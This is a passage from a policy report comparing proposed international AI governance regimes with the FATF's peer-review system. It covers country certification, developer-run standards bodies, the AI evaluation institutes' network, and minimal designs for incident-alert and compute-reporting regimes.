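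This kind of pressure can work while American chips remain the best available. But Egan and Heim warned that shutting out Chinese customers completely would encourage China to rely on its own chips and find compute elsewhere, where the United States would be unable to observe its activity. A standard that China helped write might keep some of that activity visible, but neither government has proposed one.

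American rules have also been less stable than most soft law. Since 2023 the United States has revoked a reporting order and abandoned a worldwide licensing system, the diffusion rule, while the FATF has kept and gradually extended its main Recommendations for decades. A foreign government that had hired inspectors to meet the diffusion rule would have wasted its money. An agreed set of customer checks might last longer, and a Malaysian data centre would not have to answer different questions for every supplier. Chip-exporting countries would probably still need to refuse sales to providers that ignored the checks, because a developer could otherwise avoid them by using any one country that had enough chips and did not require them.

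## What a peer-reviewed AI regime would need

An international rule on incidents or compute would achieve little unless somebody checked that countries applied it. The FATF uses peer review to check that countries apply its own standards, and several proposals would do something similar for AI. They differ mainly in whom they would check and what would happen to a country that did badly.

### Certifying countries

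*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal. It recommends that governments set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to write minimum standards for civilian AI and certify the jurisdictions that meet them. National regulators would deal with the companies, and the IAIO would check whether each country had the right laws and could enforce them. It would probably assess countries against defined outcomes, like the 11 that the FATF uses.

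To get a certificate, a country might have to license:

- frontier models whose training takes more than, for example, 10^24 operations
- companies that train models with large amounts of compute
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers that train frontier models

The IAIO would need to update these figures often, as Trager and colleagues recognise. The 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass 10^24 operations in less than a day.

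Certified countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Aviation already works a little like this. If a country's aviation regulator falls short of international standards, the United States can bar that country's airlines, including the well-run ones. This gives the airlines a reason to press their government for better inspectors, as local banks do after a grey listing.

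A stronger version would require a country to write these trade restrictions into its own law before getting a certificate. Governments usually prefer to let somebody else punish an offender, because punishment harms both sides. Under this version punishment would be automatic, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch, and that other countries might follow if a large market left.

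The import ban looks much harder to apply than the chip ban. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but anyone can download an openly released model in minutes, and a finished product may show no sign of where its AI came from.

Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, so they wouldn't have to pay for their own expert regulator. The countries with the most advanced AI might get reserved seats on its board, as the leading nuclear countries do at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, wanted governments to agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a global summit. Governments have held several AI summits since then but haven't created the IAIO.

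### Starting from the G7

Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model*, suggests building on the Hiroshima process instead. The G7 founded both that process and the FATF, which later admitted China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Shankar would also copy the FATF's regional bodies, because the risks in South-East Asia may differ from those in the United States. Shankar wrote for the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that offers AI assessments and certificates to its members.

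AI safety institutes would play the role of financial intelligence units, the national offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions. But banks are legally required to report to those units, while most developers choose what to show a safety institute. Shankar also doubts that the grey list would transfer easily to AI. Cutting a risky country off from advanced models or cloud services would first require the G7 members to agree on much more of their AI policy.

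Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argued in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites, she wrote, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. She is right about who builds AI, but the largest training runs also need sites that are hard to hide.

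*Beyond Training* (2026), which deals with the use of models after training, likewise calls the FATF's regime a closer analogy than drug-safety monitoring or aviation safety reporting. But it attributes the regime's survival to mutual evaluations and the Egmont Group, a network through which financial intelligence units exchange information. Without them, criminals could move their money to wherever the checks were weakest. Customer checks on compute would have the same weakness if countries adopted them without peer review.

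*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a model for clear rules on settling disputes and for technical help to poorer members. The technical help is worth copying, but the dispute system is a less encouraging example because the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, leaving the WTO without a working appeals body since December 2019.

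### The developers' own plan

Some frontier developers prefer a body that would vet models rather than review governments' performance. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. Passing the tests could later become a condition for selling models in the United States.

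OpenAI said in September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). The body is reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies had originally wanted federal oversight (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan, 2026).

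Such a body could start sooner than the IAIO and would probably have better technical staff. But Hassabis doesn't explain how it would get Chinese developers to submit their models, and other governments would have to trust its results. The FATF doesn't let a country leave supervising crypto firms to an industry body. A peer-reviewed regime could treat the developers' body as part of the American system and examine how independent and effective it is.

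### The FATF comparison, part by part

| Part | What the FATF has | What exists for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precise standard | 40 Recommendations with detailed notes | The Hiroshima code, the EU's code of practice and the US definition of a control incident | One text that governments agree to carry out, precise enough to mark as met or not met |
| Measurable outcomes | 11 outcomes, rated on four levels | Unofficial country grades and counts of legal provisions | Agreed results, such as the time taken to warn a victim |
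| Qualified assessors | Officials from member countries, about 200 per round | Staff of national AI institutes, who test models | People who can judge a regulator, from enough countries |
| Access to evidence | Governments submit evidence; assessors visit and question firms | Testing that depends on the consent of developers and sometimes of their government | A right to see incident reports and compute records |
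| A secretariat | Permanent staff in Paris | The OECD runs the Hiroshima reporting; Britain coordinates the institutes' network | Staff with a mandate to organise reviews and publish ratings |
| A market sanction | Banks and investors react to the lists | American chip controls | Firms with their own reasons to react to a rating |
| The states that matter | The United States, China and most financial centres | Separate groups, none of which reviews both powers | Both powers and the main data-centre hosts under one review |

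Governments could write a precise standard and hire a secretariat within a year or two if they wanted to. Working out how to measure outcomes will take more thought. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* grades countries on their participation in international mechanisms, and one of its six questions is whether a country has hosted an AI governance conference or summit since 2024. That is easy to check but is weak evidence of safety.

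Access, sanctions and membership are harder because they depend on the United States and China, which have the most to lose from an outside review.

### The institutes' network as an assessor

Governments already have technical experts working together across borders in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name a year later, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

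In the network's first joint test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to Singapore AISI, the teams recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, then discussed how these affected the results. The FATF has no equivalent test of its assessors.

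A second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, reports that nine of the ten members took part and doesn't mention the United States. A third exercise tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

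In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guide advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping logs. The members have found it harder to agree on how to report a test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement, but says participants couldn't agree on how flexible a report template should be.

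The network has no mandate to rate its members, and its work so far concerns models rather than countries. An engineer who can measure a model's hacking ability may not know whether a regulator has enough inspectors or uses its powers. China is also not a member of the network.

Even the network's coordinator, Britain's institute, can lose access to models. In 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their new models before release, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed its decision in October after British lobbying. When asked how long the new arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's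 *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A reviewer whose access depends on the US government would find it hard to give the United States a bad rating.

The network may take on more work. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories of the Paris Call for AI Security, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration, plan a public collection of results and a common framework for evaluating models that draws on the network's work. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Finlay wants to link the network to the UN's scientific panel on AI so that more countries have a say in what the network measures.

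Having the network rate countries as well would probably be a mistake. Its members can discuss failed tests openly partly because nobody grades them. The network could write the test methods and train assessors, while a separate secretariat, perhaps at the OECD, ran the reviews and published the ratings.

### Why it might not work

Very few countries have frontier developers. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere said democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) describes this as an allusion to the United States and China. FATF assessors all come from countries with banks, but no Kenyan or Finnish official has supervised a company like OpenAI.

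That is a good reason not to begin by reviewing how governments oversee safety tests. It matters less for incidents and compute, where many countries have something to review. Australia, for example, needed an office that could act on a warning about Medicare, and Malaysia has data centres full of advanced chips. The reporting system for nuclear power stations is useful even though only a little over 30 countries take part.

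The United States and China could also refuse to take part and lose almost nothing. President Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they sell in a market, and 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by late November, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. But a country that shut out American models would hurt its own businesses. The United States can also cut off access itself. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

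The United States and China might join a peer-reviewed AI regime, since both already accept this kind of review for money laundering. A Chinese official helped assess Singapore, and the FATF has just completed another evaluation of the United States. Both countries also belong to the G20, and Britain wants to make common principles for frontier AI the main subject of its G20 presidency in 2027. They could also join for one subject only. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates a group of American allies high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. A group that included China would be slower but more legitimate, and the paper considers it suitable for standards on responding to incidents. Still, none of this would make either government join, and without them a review could do little about most frontier developers.

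The slow pace of reviews is an easier problem to solve. The FATF's current round should take six years, and AI models reviewed at the start of a round that long would be obsolete by the end. But reviewers could rate things that change slowly, such as whether a regulator can demand a developer's logs and has people who understand them. They could also check a few simple measures every year. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, replaced its fixed cycle of audits with continuous monitoring for similar reasons.

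Secrecy is a harder problem. Trager and colleagues warn that governments might use an inspection body to learn a rival's technical secrets, as some are believed to have done through the International Atomic Energy Agency. They propose that reviewers examine only the national regulator, which would inspect the models. Reviewers could read a sample of incident reports in the regulator's office, with the technical details removed, and take away only dates and categories. But they would have to trust the regulator not to remove more than necessary.

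Peer review would not be able to cover military and intelligence uses. Schwab and colleagues excluded defence from their study because outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or doesn't exist. Peer reviewers would have the same difficulty, so they should state clearly that their ratings cover only civilian AI.

The last objection, that a chip sanction would look like industrial policy, is the most convincing. Silicon UK's *US Revokes Biden-Era AI Export Rule* reports that Nvidia and AMD announced large deals in Saudi Arabia the same week the United States dropped its worldwide chip limits in May 2025, and that Washington was considering a sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to an Emirati company. A country that lost access to chips after a bad rating would suspect the rating was an excuse. The sanction also wouldn't work against the United States, which is unlikely to deny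 itself chips, and it would encourage China to make more of its own chips.

Published criteria, reviewers from several countries and a chance to fix problems first would make the process fairer. A bad rating could lead to extra checks on a country's data centres before anyone considered a ban. Good ratings could also bring benefits. In June the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Access could depend partly on a country's ratings, though the United States would still have the final say.

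### A minimal design for incidents

An incident regime could begin with four commitments. Each government would:

1. name one office that takes alerts at any hour, and publish its address
2. require developers to tell that office and anyone affected within 72 hours of discovering a control incident
3. pass the alert on to any other country concerned within a day
4. record when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the affected party heard

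The 72-hour deadline matches New York's and one a think tank recommended in July 2026, as reported in Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). Near misses could be added later, perhaps through Singapore's proposed pilot. Once a year, two or three officials from other members would visit each office, read a random sample of closed cases and publish a rating for timeliness.

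The first test would be a drill in which a small secretariat sends each office an unannounced practice alert and measures how long it takes to get a reply from someone with the authority to act. A sensible first target would be such a reply from 90% of offices within 24 hours. The Services Australia inbox that received OpenAI's warning would have failed, while the Australian Signals Directorate would probably have passed.

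Reviewers could later measure how long developers take to report real incidents. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia and Anthropic's to the Philadelphia police would both have missed the 72-hour deadline.

This design has a usable definition, a measurable result and probably enough assessors, since reading case files takes less technical skill than testing a model. It lacks a secretariat, Chinese participation and, above all, a US federal law requiring developers to report. It has no market sanction either, but it might work without one at first, because members would get useful warnings in return.

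A small group of governments could start exchanging alerts long before it agreed on standards for how developers contain their models, which would need technical inspections. About 400 scientists asked in October for an international body that would set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

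### A minimal design for compute

A compute regime would need more from its members, because each would have to collect records from private firms:

1. Compute providers identify every customer that uses more than 10^25 operations in 12 months, which is about 800 chips like those in the earlier example running all year.
2. They report the customer's identity, owners and total use to a national register. Companies with their own data centres report their own use.
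3. The national registers compare totals for customers with the same owner.
4. A technical committee proposes a new threshold every year, and its figure stands unless the members agree by consensus to change it.

The last rule follows the FATF's practice on listing proposals, so a single government couldn't block changes to the threshold. Peer reviewers would visit a few data centres in each country and check whether chip sales, power use and the provider's records matched.

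The regime's first test could use invented customers. The secretariat would give the registers of three countries fictitious records of a training run of 10^26 operations, split equally among three providers, one in each country. Each provider's customer would be a different shell company, but all three companies would have the same owner. The registers would pass if they identified the owner and added up the operations within 30 days. The test would cost very little, reveal nothing about real customers, and check how well countries trace company owners, which most do badly.

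Even a perfect result would show only that the registers can handle the records they receive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, about the comparison with banking, that no intermediary sees what companies do with their own chips.

Compute is less ready for peer review than incident reporting. There is no agreed standard or secretariat, few assessors understand both cloud billing and power data, and providers have no general duty to report large customers. Chip controls are an existing sanction, but the United States decides how to use them. The regime could hardly start without the United States, whose companies rent out much of the world's compute. China's membership would not be needed at the start if Malaysia, Singapore and other large hosts of data centres joined.
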